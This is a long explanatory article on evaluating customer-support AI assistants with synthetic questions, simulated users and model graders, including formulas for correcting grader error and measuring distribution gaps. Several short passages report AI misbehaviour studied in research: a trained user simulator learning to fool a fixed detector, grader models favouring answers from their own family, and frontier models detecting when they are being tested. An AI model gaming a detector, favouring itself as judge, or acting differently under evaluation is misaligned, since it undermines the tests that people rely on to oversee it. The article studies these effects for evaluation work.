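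These participants were role-playing, with none of their own money at stake. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had role-played badly, which may have removed some of the confusion that real customers cause. But evidence from actual behavior supports the same conclusion. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, including customer service conversations. Models simulating these users produced what the paper calls a "positive average person": they predicted too much activity, made different users too similar, and were too polite.

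### How far simulators are from the range of real users

A simulator could produce believable users but too many of the same kind, so Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared whole collections of users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They extracted each user's goal from 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped these descriptions into 500 clusters with k-means and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how real and simulated users were spread over the clusters.

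Two sets of real users also differ, so the study needed a baseline. For each conversation, Mehri and colleagues found another real user with a similar goal, and then compared the two sets of people:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |

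Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users most closely in coding conversations, but it rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users, and it added greetings and thanks that real users seldom wrote. In writing conversations, UserLM-8b, a small model trained to act as a user, did better (0.411), but its training data also came from WildChat.

The last row shows the proposed remedy, which is to pick one of two simulators at random for each conversation. This helped when the two behaved differently, but the remaining divergence was still about eight times the baseline for coding and 23 times for writing. Mixing two similar simulators worked worse than using the better one alone. Many simulators are similar, with 30% of pairwise comparisons giving a divergence below 0.10. Good results for an assistant with two simulators may therefore only reflect an error common to both.

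### Following the script and behaving like a person

In the support company's duplicate-payment test, the simulated customer is supposed to give the payment date only if the assistant asks. If the customer mentions it at once, the test can't show whether the assistant would have asked. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures how well simulators follow such instructions. Jain and Sandhu used 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and kept GPT-5.5 as the agent while seven models took turns as the customer. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote criteria from each customer's private instructions and later judged the conversations. A simulator's fidelity score is the share of conversations in which it met every criterion that applied.

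The agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on who played the customer. In 24.4% of the conversations where it succeeded, the simulated customer had broken its instructions. The most common violation was revealing information too early, such as opening with a name and phone number before the agent asked for them. Early disclosure changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call. Customers who abandoned or changed their goal were less common, but they lowered the success rate by about 52 points.

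The agent's success rate is a poor way to choose a simulator. On telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but the two simulators' fidelity scores were 47.4% and 73.7%, respectively. Fidelity scores also miss some violations. Of 54 telecom conversations in which the simulated customer failed to take a required action, 23 met every fidelity criterion.

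Jain and Sandhu stress that their score doesn't measure human likeness. A person who misreads the instructions or forgets a detail would fail their test despite behaving as customers do. The company needs a simulator that keeps to the script if it wants to check whether its assistant asks for the payment date. To estimate how often customers will get their money back, it needs one that also misunderstands, leaves things out and gives up about as often as real customers do.

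### Models trained to act as users

General-purpose assistants are trained to be helpful and complete, so they are poorly suited to playing a customer who just writes "refund?". Some researchers instead train models on the user's side of real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants appear to perform substantially worse with these simulated users than with ones created by prompting. But a realistic style doesn't help if the model loses track of its task. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which they attribute to the model's weakness at following instructions.

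In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on WildChat users' messages. They then rewarded it for conveying the information in its instructions, ending the conversation at the right time, and fooling a detector that separates real conversations from simulated ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because the model soon learned to fool a fixed one by sending fewer, much longer messages.

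The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, produced a valid conversation 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. To be valid, a conversation had to end properly, cover at least 80% of the instructions and pass as natural, among other conditions. The naturalness test is fairly lenient, since a conversation needs to get past only one of three detectors. When prompted to act as a user, GPT-5.6-Sol stayed on task but passed as natural only 10.2% of the time.

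Other projects change what the model learns from. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds users' own explanations of why they sent each message. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators and prompted models rated 909 conversations that people had also rated. The trained simulators' ratings correlated better with the human ratings.

A company with few real conversations might train a simulator on generated ones. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes a month-long project at Stanford in which Wu and Khatua trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies to Reddit posts and another on about 10,000 real replies, with the same method and computing power. The reward measured how similar the model's reply was to the one in the data. It rose steadily on synthetic replies but barely moved on real ones.

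To find out why, they measured how well Qwen3-8B, a model trained on neither set, could predict each kind of reply. Replies by GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable as Qwen's own, while people's replies varied far more and were harder to predict. Some people mocked the poster or analyzed why Reddit was becoming political, which the models rarely did. A model's score on synthetic data may therefore rise only because it is learning to write like another model.

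Part of the difficulty may lie in the reward, since a person could have answered the same post in many ways and the data contain only one. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead reward a reply that a judge can't tell apart from something the user might have written. This worked better than training to match the recorded reply, in both chat and Reddit discussions.

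### The case for simulators

Simulated users can hold the same 500 conversations overnight with every new version of an assistant. Using people would cost too much, and they wouldn't behave the same way each time. Despite their findings, Zhou and colleagues defend simulators as fast, repeatable tools for comparing many models. Laban and colleagues also present their simulation as a way to study models, not users.

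This defence applies to claims about how the assistant performs under fixed conditions. If the new version completes 80% of the refund scenarios and the old one 65%, with the same simulated customers and enough runs to rule out chance, then the new version handles those customers better. A simulated conversation can also expose a fault, such as a false statement that a refund has gone through. But the company has to keep the simulating model and its instructions unchanged. If it had switched that model from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 between versions, Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that an unchanged agent could have seemed to improve by nine points.

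The defence doesn't extend to the success rate with real customers, their satisfaction, or whether the assistant works equally well for different groups of them. Even a ranking can be wrong if the simulated user favours some agents. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built ten faults into simulated users, including a preference for one agent and a habit of approving broken work. Four existing sets of checks each caught six at most, and none caught the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranks. A new set of checks caught all ten. When the team used it to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the users.

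To support claims about real users, *Sim2Real* recommends having people complete a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard ones from every domain, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. The support company could ask 30 people who have never worked on the assistant to try both versions on a few scenarios each. The company should include customers who write in different dialects and let everyone leave when they would normally give up.

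## Grading the answers and testing the grader

The company has to grade the assistant's answers for correctness, whether the questions come from customers, a generator or simulated users. A person could grade 200 answers in a few days, but every new version produces thousands, so the company needs a program to grade them. That program also makes mistakes, which can raise or lower the assistant's score.

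### Ways to score an answer

Exact matching compares the reply with the expected text. It suits order numbers, yes-or-no answers and database entries, and costs almost nothing to run. It works badly on free text, as it did on Chirkova and colleagues' date questions.

A language model can grade a reply by deciding whether it means the same thing as a reference answer, but models differ in how strict they are. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 verdicts on math problems from each of three grader models. Gemma-2-27b was too lenient, with a false-positive rate of 15%, while GPT-4o never accepted a wrong answer but had a false-negative rate of 10%. All the errors involved units. The graders still agreed on which of the tested models did better.

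A rubric can cover questions with many acceptable answers, but vague criteria can lead to wrong grades. Santillán Cooper and colleagues give the example of an engineer whose toxicity criterion flags a support chatbot when it tries to show empathy by repeating an angry customer's words. He finds the problem by generating toxic, harmless and borderline replies, then rewrites the criterion.

In pairwise grading, a model picks the better of two replies. This is useful for comparing versions, but both replies may be wrong, and the order in which the model reads them can decide the result. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge pairs of answers in both orders, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of cases. Those models date from 2024, but running both orders and counting a reversal as a tie is an easy precaution.

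### Microsoft's test with damaged answers

Microsoft tests many of its Copilot Studio graders on answers whose faults it already knows:

1. Define a test agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions about refunds.
2. Generate realistic questions for it.
3. Generate a good answer to each question.
4. Damage some of the answers, each in a specific way, and record which ones and how.
5. Run the grader on all the answers and compare its verdicts with the record.

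Suppose the support company generates 300 good answers about refunds and damages 100 of them. It changes the 30-day limit to 14 days in some, removes the link to the form in others, and falsely says in the rest that the refund has gone through. The grader flags 90 of the damaged answers, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.90. It passes 190 of the 200 undamaged answers, so its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.95. The company needs both figures because a grader that flagged everything would have a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0.

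A test of the grader should also calculate the true positive rate, the share of damaged answers the grader catches, for each kind of damage. A grader that reads only the reply can notice a missing link but can't tell whether a refund went through. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test in which eight kinds of error were inserted into the work of agents that handle patients' records. Graders needed the record system's responses to catch errors that didn't show in the final answers, and seeing the agent's reasoning helped little.

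The inserted errors need checking, since a changed word may leave an answer correct. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical answers, a model checks that each inserted error is of the intended type, could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fits the surrounding text. The researchers spot-checked the model's reasoning. The support company should also have someone read the supposedly sound answers, because an accidental fault in one would make the grader's correct flag look like a false alarm.

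A second useful test is to alter an answer's form but not its content, and check whether the grader's verdict stays the same, as it should. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that makes such changes by rewording, reformatting, lengthening or shortening the answer. Microsoft's article explains its method but gives no TPR or TNR for any of its graders, so it doesn't show how accurate they are.

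### Correcting the score for the grader's mistakes

Once the company knows the two rates, it can correct the share of answers that the grader flags. Let f be the true failure rate. The grader correctly flags f × TPR of all answers and wrongly flags (1 − f) × (1 − TNR), so

flagged rate = f × TPR + (1 − f) × (1 − TNR).

Collecting the terms that contain f gives

flagged rate = f × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR),

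and solving for f gives

f = (flagged rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The table applies the grader from the example to 10,000 answers at several failure rates:

| Answers | True failure rate | Failures flagged | Sound answers flagged | Reported failure rate |
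|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare fault | 1% | 90 | 495 | 5.85% |
| Billing | 10% | 900 | 450 | 13.5% |
| All themes, as in real use | 21% | 1,890 | 395 | 22.85% |
| Refunds | 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 30.5% |
| Account access | 60% | 5,400 | 200 | 56% |

The grader overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is true of imperfect graders in general. This grader's two kinds of mistake, failing good answers and passing bad ones, cancel out when the true failure rate is one third.

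The distortion is worst for the rare fault, where about 85% of the flags are false alarms. If the company halved that fault's true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 5.85% to 5.43%.

The formula recovers the true 1%, since (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.01, but only if the company knows the TNR almost exactly. If the true TNR were 0.94, the grader would flag 6.84% of the answers, and a company that still assumed 0.95 would estimate 2.2%. A test on 200 sound answers can't reliably distinguish 0.94 from 0.95.

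Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. In terms of failures, with n graded answers, and with s sound and w wrong answers for measuring the grader, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − f)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/s + f² × TPR(1 − TPR)/w] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²,

where r is the flagged rate. Grading more answers shrinks only the first term. Reducing the other two takes more answers whose correctness is known.

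The company already has 200 randomly chosen conversations that a person has checked, with 158 right answers and 42 wrong ones. From these alone, the estimated overall failure rate is 21%, give or take 6 points. If the company uses them to measure the grader's accuracy and then has the grader score all 10,000 conversations, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. For a fault that occurs 1% of the time, using the grader would widen the margin from roughly 1.4 points to 3.6, again with 200 checked answers. A grader this accurate narrows the margin only when the failure rate is above about 8%.

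Real graders may not reach even that standard. Lee and colleagues tested seven models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to improve on using the human votes alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another test.

For rare faults, the company can use the grader as a first filter and have someone read everything it flags. In the example, that person would read 585 answers and confirm 90 failures, while 585 answers picked at random would contain only about six. Dividing the 90 confirmed failures by the TPR gives an estimate of 100 failures in 10,000 answers, which doesn't depend on the TNR.

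The correction is riskier when the company compares two versions. A grader may be better at spotting one version's mistakes, for example if the other version writes longer and more confident replies. In an example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but a grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

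The cause was the formula's denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. It was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between them. No formula can correct for a grader that is almost guessing, so the company needs a better one when J is close to zero.

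### Damaged answers and natural errors

These corrections also assume that the grader catches the assistant's own mistakes as often as it catches deliberate damage. A damaged answer is usually a good reply with one clear fault. A natural failure may be vague, partly right, or a good answer to a different question. The last of these was the problem in 60 of the 240 complaints.

Evidence from other fields suggests that artificial errors are too uniform. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), faults in conditions and boundaries made up 68% of the model-written errors. Students' real errors were more varied, and 28% fit none of the named categories. Human annotators still rated the artificial errors as more plausible, because each one looked like a single textbook misconception. So asking people whether damaged answers look realistic won't reveal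 this problem.

Graders are also less accurate on less tidy work. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 high school students' exam answers and 224 model-written answers to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's mark was at least two points off the expert's for 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the model-written ones. The other three graders also did worse on the students' answers. When a second person re-marked 50 of the students' answers, no mark differed by two points or more, so the marking scheme didn't cause the graders' errors. The comparison is only an analogy for the support company, because its assistant is a language model and its mistakes may be easier for another model to follow.

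In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, the automatic check agreed with people much less about real users' objections to model-written answers than about deliberate damage to answers. How well graders detect damage also depends on its kind. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), graders found most of the false findings that researchers had inserted into reports, but undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one.

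A lower TPR on natural errors would make the assistant look better than it is. If the support company's grader catches only 60% of them, it will flag 16.6% of the answers from real use. Correcting that figure with the TPR of 0.90 measured on the damaged answers gives a failure rate of 13.6%, although the true rate is 21%.

To find the real TPR and TNR, the company needs people to label the assistant's own answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. It can start with the 200 conversations it has already checked. If the grader flags 27 of the 42 wrong answers, its TPR on natural errors is about 0.64, and the result for damaged answers was too high. With so few failures, the true value could be from about 0.5 to 0.8, so the company should label more answers. It mustn't pick only answers that the grader flagged, because that would leave out the failures the grader missed.

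Damaged answers are still useful during development for checking whether a new grading instruction catches outdated refund limits. Microsoft relies mainly on human labels for some graders, but most often it combines human labels with generated data.

### When one model family writes, answers and grades

A company may use the same model to write the test questions, answer them and grade the answers. Suppose the model learned an outdated 14-day refund limit from public help pages. It could write "14 days" in the reference answer, repeat that limit when acting as the assistant, and then mark its own reply correct. The reply would get a perfect score even though it would give customers the wrong limit.

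Santillán Cooper and colleagues heard recurring worries about synthetic data when they interviewed five IBM practitioners while developing EvalAssist, a tool for refining grading criteria. One feared that models would echo their own patterns without revealing anything new. Another warned that using generated data for both training and testing could inflate scores. The practitioners also doubted that generated examples could capture subjective criteria such as "inclusive". Only one of the five often used synthetic data for evaluation, for example to expand a client's 10 question-and-answer pairs to 30. Interviews with five people at one company can't show how common these views are, but the risks are real. EvalAssist lets users choose different models for generating and grading.

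A grader from another company may have been trained on the same outdated help pages, so changing the grader doesn't solve the refund problem. Someone has to check the reference answer against the current page.

Models may also favor answers from their own family, and changing the grader can help with this. The bias is hard to measure because those answers might simply be better. Awuni and colleagues found that the obvious measure, how much more a grader supports its own family than the others, mostly tracked the quality of the answers. By that measure, the Qwen grader had a bias of 16 points and the Yi grader had none.

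The researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three, while Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. All four families did better with their own family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. This advantage persisted when the researchers accounted for human judgments of quality. Much of it was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge, so a judge may favor writing that resembles its own.

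Other results suggest that poor judgment explains part of the apparent favoritism. A model that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses models of similar ability as a baseline to separate such errors from real favoritism. This removed nearly 99% of the apparent self-preference on a set of math problems, but on the MMLU exam, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

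A newer study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), supports Awuni and colleagues' results. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias, so removing names from the support company's test would do little to reduce it.

Regrading a sample with a model from a second family is a better check. *BrokenMath* (2025), a test of whether models try to prove false theorems, did this with GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast and got almost identical scores. This check matters most when the company compares versions built on different families. If both versions run on the same model, any favoritism should largely cancel out.

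### ImpactBench and agreement with experts

These problems combine in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether ten models help or harm the people who talk to them. Its 809 metrics include whether a model encourages users to think for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged all 48,540 conversations. Sonnet and Luna were also among the ten models tested.

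The two GPT-5.6 models ranked first and second on both showing helpful behavior and avoiding harmful behavior. The grader may have favored them, or they may simply be better models. GPT-5.6 Terra led Claude Sonnet 5 by only 2.1 points on helpful behavior and 4.8 on avoiding harm, gaps small enough for a modest bias to matter. Favoritism is much less likely to explain Terra's lead of nearly 39 points over DeepSeek V4 Flash on avoiding harm.

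To check the judge, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 19 outside experts rate conversations for 18 of the metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. Kappa allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C).

C, the agreement expected by chance, depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. The two published figures imply that C was 0.5, which would be the case if either the judge or the experts passed half the conversations. Kappa is then (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.667, so the judge's agreement with the experts was two thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

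That is a respectable result for a subjective task, but it doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. If its true positive and true negative rates were both 0.833, a true pass rate of 78% would appear as about 69%, close to the 68.7% that the suite reports for helpful behavior. The agreement figure also covers few of the metrics. On four metrics that several experts rated, pairs of experts gave the same rating only 44% to 73% of the time, so part of the disagreement comes from the criteria. When the judge graded 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for only 82.5% of them.

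Kappa also changes with the failure rate, even when the grader stays the same. The support company's grader, with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.95, would agree with a perfect human reader about 94% of the time when 21% of answers are wrong, for a kappa of 0.82. When only 1% are wrong, agreement would rise to 95% but kappa would fall to 0.25. Readers can't correct the score using only agreement or kappa, so a company should also publish the TPR and TNR, along with the number of human-labeled answers behind each.

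## Measuring the distance between synthetic and real questions

A reliable grader makes the score correct for the questions in the test, but those may differ from the ones customers ask. The support company can measure the difference by comparing its 300 generated questions, a hundred on each theme, with the 200 conversations it drew at random from its real traffic.

### What to compare

Two sets of questions can match in one respect and differ in another, so the company needs several measures. Kucia and Gawlik compare five properties in their study of the Warsaw student chatbot. A developer can check the first four before running the system at all:

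| Property | Suitable measures | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Topic mix | Jensen–Shannon divergence, Gini coefficient | A theme for each question |
| Length and phrasing | Cliff's delta, share of very short questions, a classifier | Only the text |
| Documents needed | Number of different sources, share of questions that rely on the top three | A source page for each question |
| Answerability | Share of questions that the documents can answer | The same source pages |
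| Retrieval | Hit@5 | A working search |

Synthetic questions that match real ones in one property can still give misleading results. The keyword-style queries that Hussain and Nielbo generated for the Danish encyclopedia were about as short as real ones, averaging 6.5 words, but they had a richer vocabulary and still exaggerated the benefit of the expensive search method. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) also reports that generated questions were more specific and technical than people's questions in three of the four collections it compares.

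### The difference in topic mix

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one distribution describes another. If P(c) is the share of real questions on theme c and Q(c) is the share of test questions on it, then

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all themes of P(c) × log₂(P(c) / Q(c)).

For the support assistant, with real shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and a test set split equally three ways, KL(P‖Q) is 0.29 bits and KL(Q‖P) is 0.35 bits. The values differ because the two directions respond to different faults. Mehri and colleagues explain that KL(P‖Q) is high when the synthetic set lacks things that real users do, while KL(Q‖P) is high when it contains things that real users rarely do.

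KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite if the test has no questions at all on a theme that users ask about, as happened with the academic calendar in Warsaw. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q).

| Theme | Real share, P | Test share, Q | Average, M | P × log₂(P/M) | Q × log₂(Q/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
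| Billing | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.218 | −0.162 |
| Refunds | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.317 | −0.023 | 0.025 |
| Account access | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.217 | −0.112 | 0.207 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.070 |

The average of 0.083 and 0.070 is about 0.076 bits. To see what the unit means, suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two sets, then draws a question from it. Identifying the set with certainty takes 1 bit of information, and the question's theme supplies 0.076 bits on average.

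The same mismatch can produce different figures depending on how it is calculated. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693 instead of 1, and 0.076 becomes 0.053. Some programs return the square root of the divergence, known as the Jensen–Shannon distance, which turns 0.076 into 0.28. Merging themes also lowers the divergence or leaves it unchanged. If the company combined refunds and account access, the divergence would fall from 0.076 to 0.052. A divergence over three themes therefore can't be compared with one over eighteen.

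A test can also have a low divergence and still leave out an important topic. A test with no account questions, but with billing and refunds in the right proportion to each other, would have a divergence of 0.052. That is lower than the equal-shares test's divergence, but the test would miss all 600 wrong answers on account access. The company should always publish each topic's share next to the divergence.

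The total variation distance is easier to understand for colleagues who don't work with logarithms. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, and is 0.27 for the support assistant. This means that 27% of the test questions, or 80 of the 300, would have to change theme for the mix to match real traffic.

### Concentration, length and documents

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, shows how strongly questions concentrate on a few themes. With k themes, it is

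G = the sum of the differences between every pair of shares / k.

The pairs of real shares differ by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so G = 1.0 / 3 = 0.33. The equal-shares test has a G of 0. If every question fell into one theme, G would be (k − 1) / k, which is close to 1 when there are many themes. The Gini coefficient does not depend on which theme is largest. A test with 60% account questions and 10% billing questions would also have a G of 0.33, although its JS divergence from real traffic would be 0.29 bits.

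To compare lengths, Cliff's delta takes every possible pair of one generated and one real question:

delta = (pairs in which the generated question is longer − pairs in which the real one is longer) / all pairs.

Suppose three generated questions have 8, 12 and 15 words and three real ones have 2, 5 and 9. The generated question is longer in eight of the nine pairs and shorter in one, so delta is 7/9, or 0.78. A delta of 0 means neither set tends to be longer, and a delta of 1 means every generated question is longer than every real one. Unlike a difference in averages, delta doesn't depend much on a few very long messages. It can still fail to show that the generated set has no one-word questions, so the company should count those separately.

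The company should use question sets of the same size when it compares how many different documents they need, since a larger set will usually need more. The share of questions that rely on the three most-needed documents depends much less on set size.

### Asking a classifier to tell the sets apart

All of these measures find only differences that somebody thought to look for. A classifier, a program trained to sort items into groups, can find others. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure and credit the idea to a 2003 paper by Friedman:

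1. Take equal numbers of real and generated questions and label each with its origin.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the origin.
4. Measure its accuracy on the questions set aside.
5. Work out how likely that accuracy would be if the classifier were only guessing.

If the two sets came from the same distribution, a classifier trained to tell them apart should have an accuracy close to 50%. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared sets of papers from a machine learning conference. Their neural network detected a difference essentially every time when the sets covered different subjects, and falsely detected one in 0.2% of trials when they covered the same subject.

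The support company could train a classifier to tell its 200 real questions from 200 generated ones, using half of the 400 for training and the other half for testing. A classifier that guessed would average 50% accuracy, with a standard error of √(1 / (4 × 200)), or 3.5 percentage points. It would score 56% or higher only about one time in twenty. If the company's classifier scores 70%, the two sets clearly differ.

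A score below 56% would be weaker evidence that the synthetic and real questions match. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 55% would exceed the threshold in only about 41% of tests. With 800 questions set aside, it would exceed the threshold in about 88%.

The classifier can also help improve the generator. The company can read the generated questions the classifier identified most confidently and look for shared features, such as greetings, complete sentences or an exact payment date. Without the classifier's help, human readers may notice as little as Chalkidis's annotators did. Language models may do better, since frontier models distinguish tests from real use well above chance in *EvalDetectBench* (2026).

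However, a classifier can reach high accuracy for a trivial reason. The company replaced customers' names with labels such as "CUSTOMER-1", so a classifier could recognize real questions by the labels alone. The company should remove these labels from both sets before the test. It should also keep all ten versions of a generated combination on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the classifier may recognize near-copies of questions it was trained on.

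### Why a distance needs a baseline

A divergence of 0.076 or an accuracy of 80% means little until the company knows what the same measure gives for two sets of real questions.

Part of the difference is due to chance. For a random sample of n questions sorted into k themes, the expected JS divergence from the traffic it came from is about 0.18 × (k − 1) / n bits. Between two such samples, it is twice that. If the company splits its 200 real conversations into random halves, the halves will differ by about 0.007 bits on average and rarely by more than 0.02, so its figure of 0.076 is too large to be due to chance. With more themes or fewer questions, the divergence expected by chance would be higher.

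Real users also differ for reasons other than chance. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained classifiers to tell seven public collections of conversations apart. They removed markers such as redaction labels and hid the chatbots' replies, so that the classifiers had only the users' messages. With 40,000 training conversations per collection, accuracy was well above 50% even for related pairs:

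| Pair of real collections | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two releases of WildChat | 62.8% |
| Two collections from Chatbot Arena | 77.4% |
| Two collections of chats that users shared | 86.8% |

If a classifier separates generated questions from WildChat questions with 80% accuracy, that doesn't show that the generated questions look artificial, because a classifier might separate questions from two groups of real users equally well.

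Suh and Chang next checked whether familiar categories could explain the differences. For three pairs of collections, they selected subsets with the same mix of topics, purposes and kinds of follow-up, and the same distribution of lengths. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points and stayed between 74.9% and 83.2%. A test set can evidently match real traffic in these categories and in length but still differ from it in other ways.

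They also chose subsets that the classifier scored alike. For one pair, this reduced the total variation distance between the users' purposes from 13.05 points to 1.57. Random halves of a single collection differed by 1.27 points, so the remaining distance was barely more than chance would produce. Giving the distance between two real samples next to the measured value is a good pattern for any report of a distance.

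Baselines can differ greatly even within one study. Mehri and colleagues found a divergence of 0.32 between two groups of real users for one way of describing users' behavior, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for their main measure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI similarly use real traffic as the baseline for how often a model suspects that it is being tested.

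The support company could compare 200 conversations from the first half of the month with 200 from the second, using the same classifier and the same amount of training data as for the generated questions. The amount matters because Suh and Chang's accuracy on a three-way comparison rose from 65.3% to 72.5% when they used all of the training data instead of 1%. If the classifier tells the two halves of the month apart with 54% accuracy and real from generated questions with 85% accuracy, most of the difference between real and generated questions comes from the generator.

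Even with a baseline, no distance is small enough to make a score trustworthy. The support assistant's score on the equal-shares test is 12 points too low because the assistant does much worse on account questions than on billing ones. If it answered 79% correctly in every theme, the same divergence of 0.076 would cause no error.

### The Warsaw university study

Kucia and Gawlik applied all five comparisons to MiNIonek, a chatbot that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships and university procedures. Google's Gemini Notebook, then called NotebookLM, generated the 1,851 synthetic questions from 165 of the faculty's web pages and documents. The chatbot was not yet in use, so the survey asked the 89 students what they had recently needed to know. Removing duplicates left the 322 real questions.

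Two people who studied at the faculty and had assembled the chatbot's documents did the labeling. They sorted the students' questions into categories, settled the list, and only then applied it to the generated questions. This kept the categories close to what students wanted to do. They also matched each student question to the page that answered it, if there was one:

| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
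|---|---|---|
| Average length, words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Gini coefficient of the categories | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Share of the three largest categories | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share of the three most-needed sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions with no single static source | 0% | 49% |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the category distributions of the students' questions and the generated ones was 0.203 bits. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. The share of questions about internships was about four times as large in the generated set, and the share about theses was about five times as large. The generator spread its questions across the documents, while students repeatedly asked about a few things they needed soon.

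Cliff's delta for length was 0.917, which means that a randomly chosen generated question was longer than a randomly chosen student question about 96% of the time, counting ties as half.

The 157 student questions without a static source needed live data, depended on the student's own circumstances, or were too vague to match to one page. Many were about the most popular topics. Only 47% of questions about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabuses and electives had a static source. None of the generated questions tested how the chatbot handles questions without one.

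The researchers ran three versions of the search on the generated questions and on the 165 student questions that did have a source. (That this equals the number of documents behind the generated questions is a coincidence.) Two versions compared embeddings, using different database software. The third also matched keywords with BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to rare words:

| Search | Hit@5, generated | Hit@5, students | Seconds per question |
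|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (ChromaDB) | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
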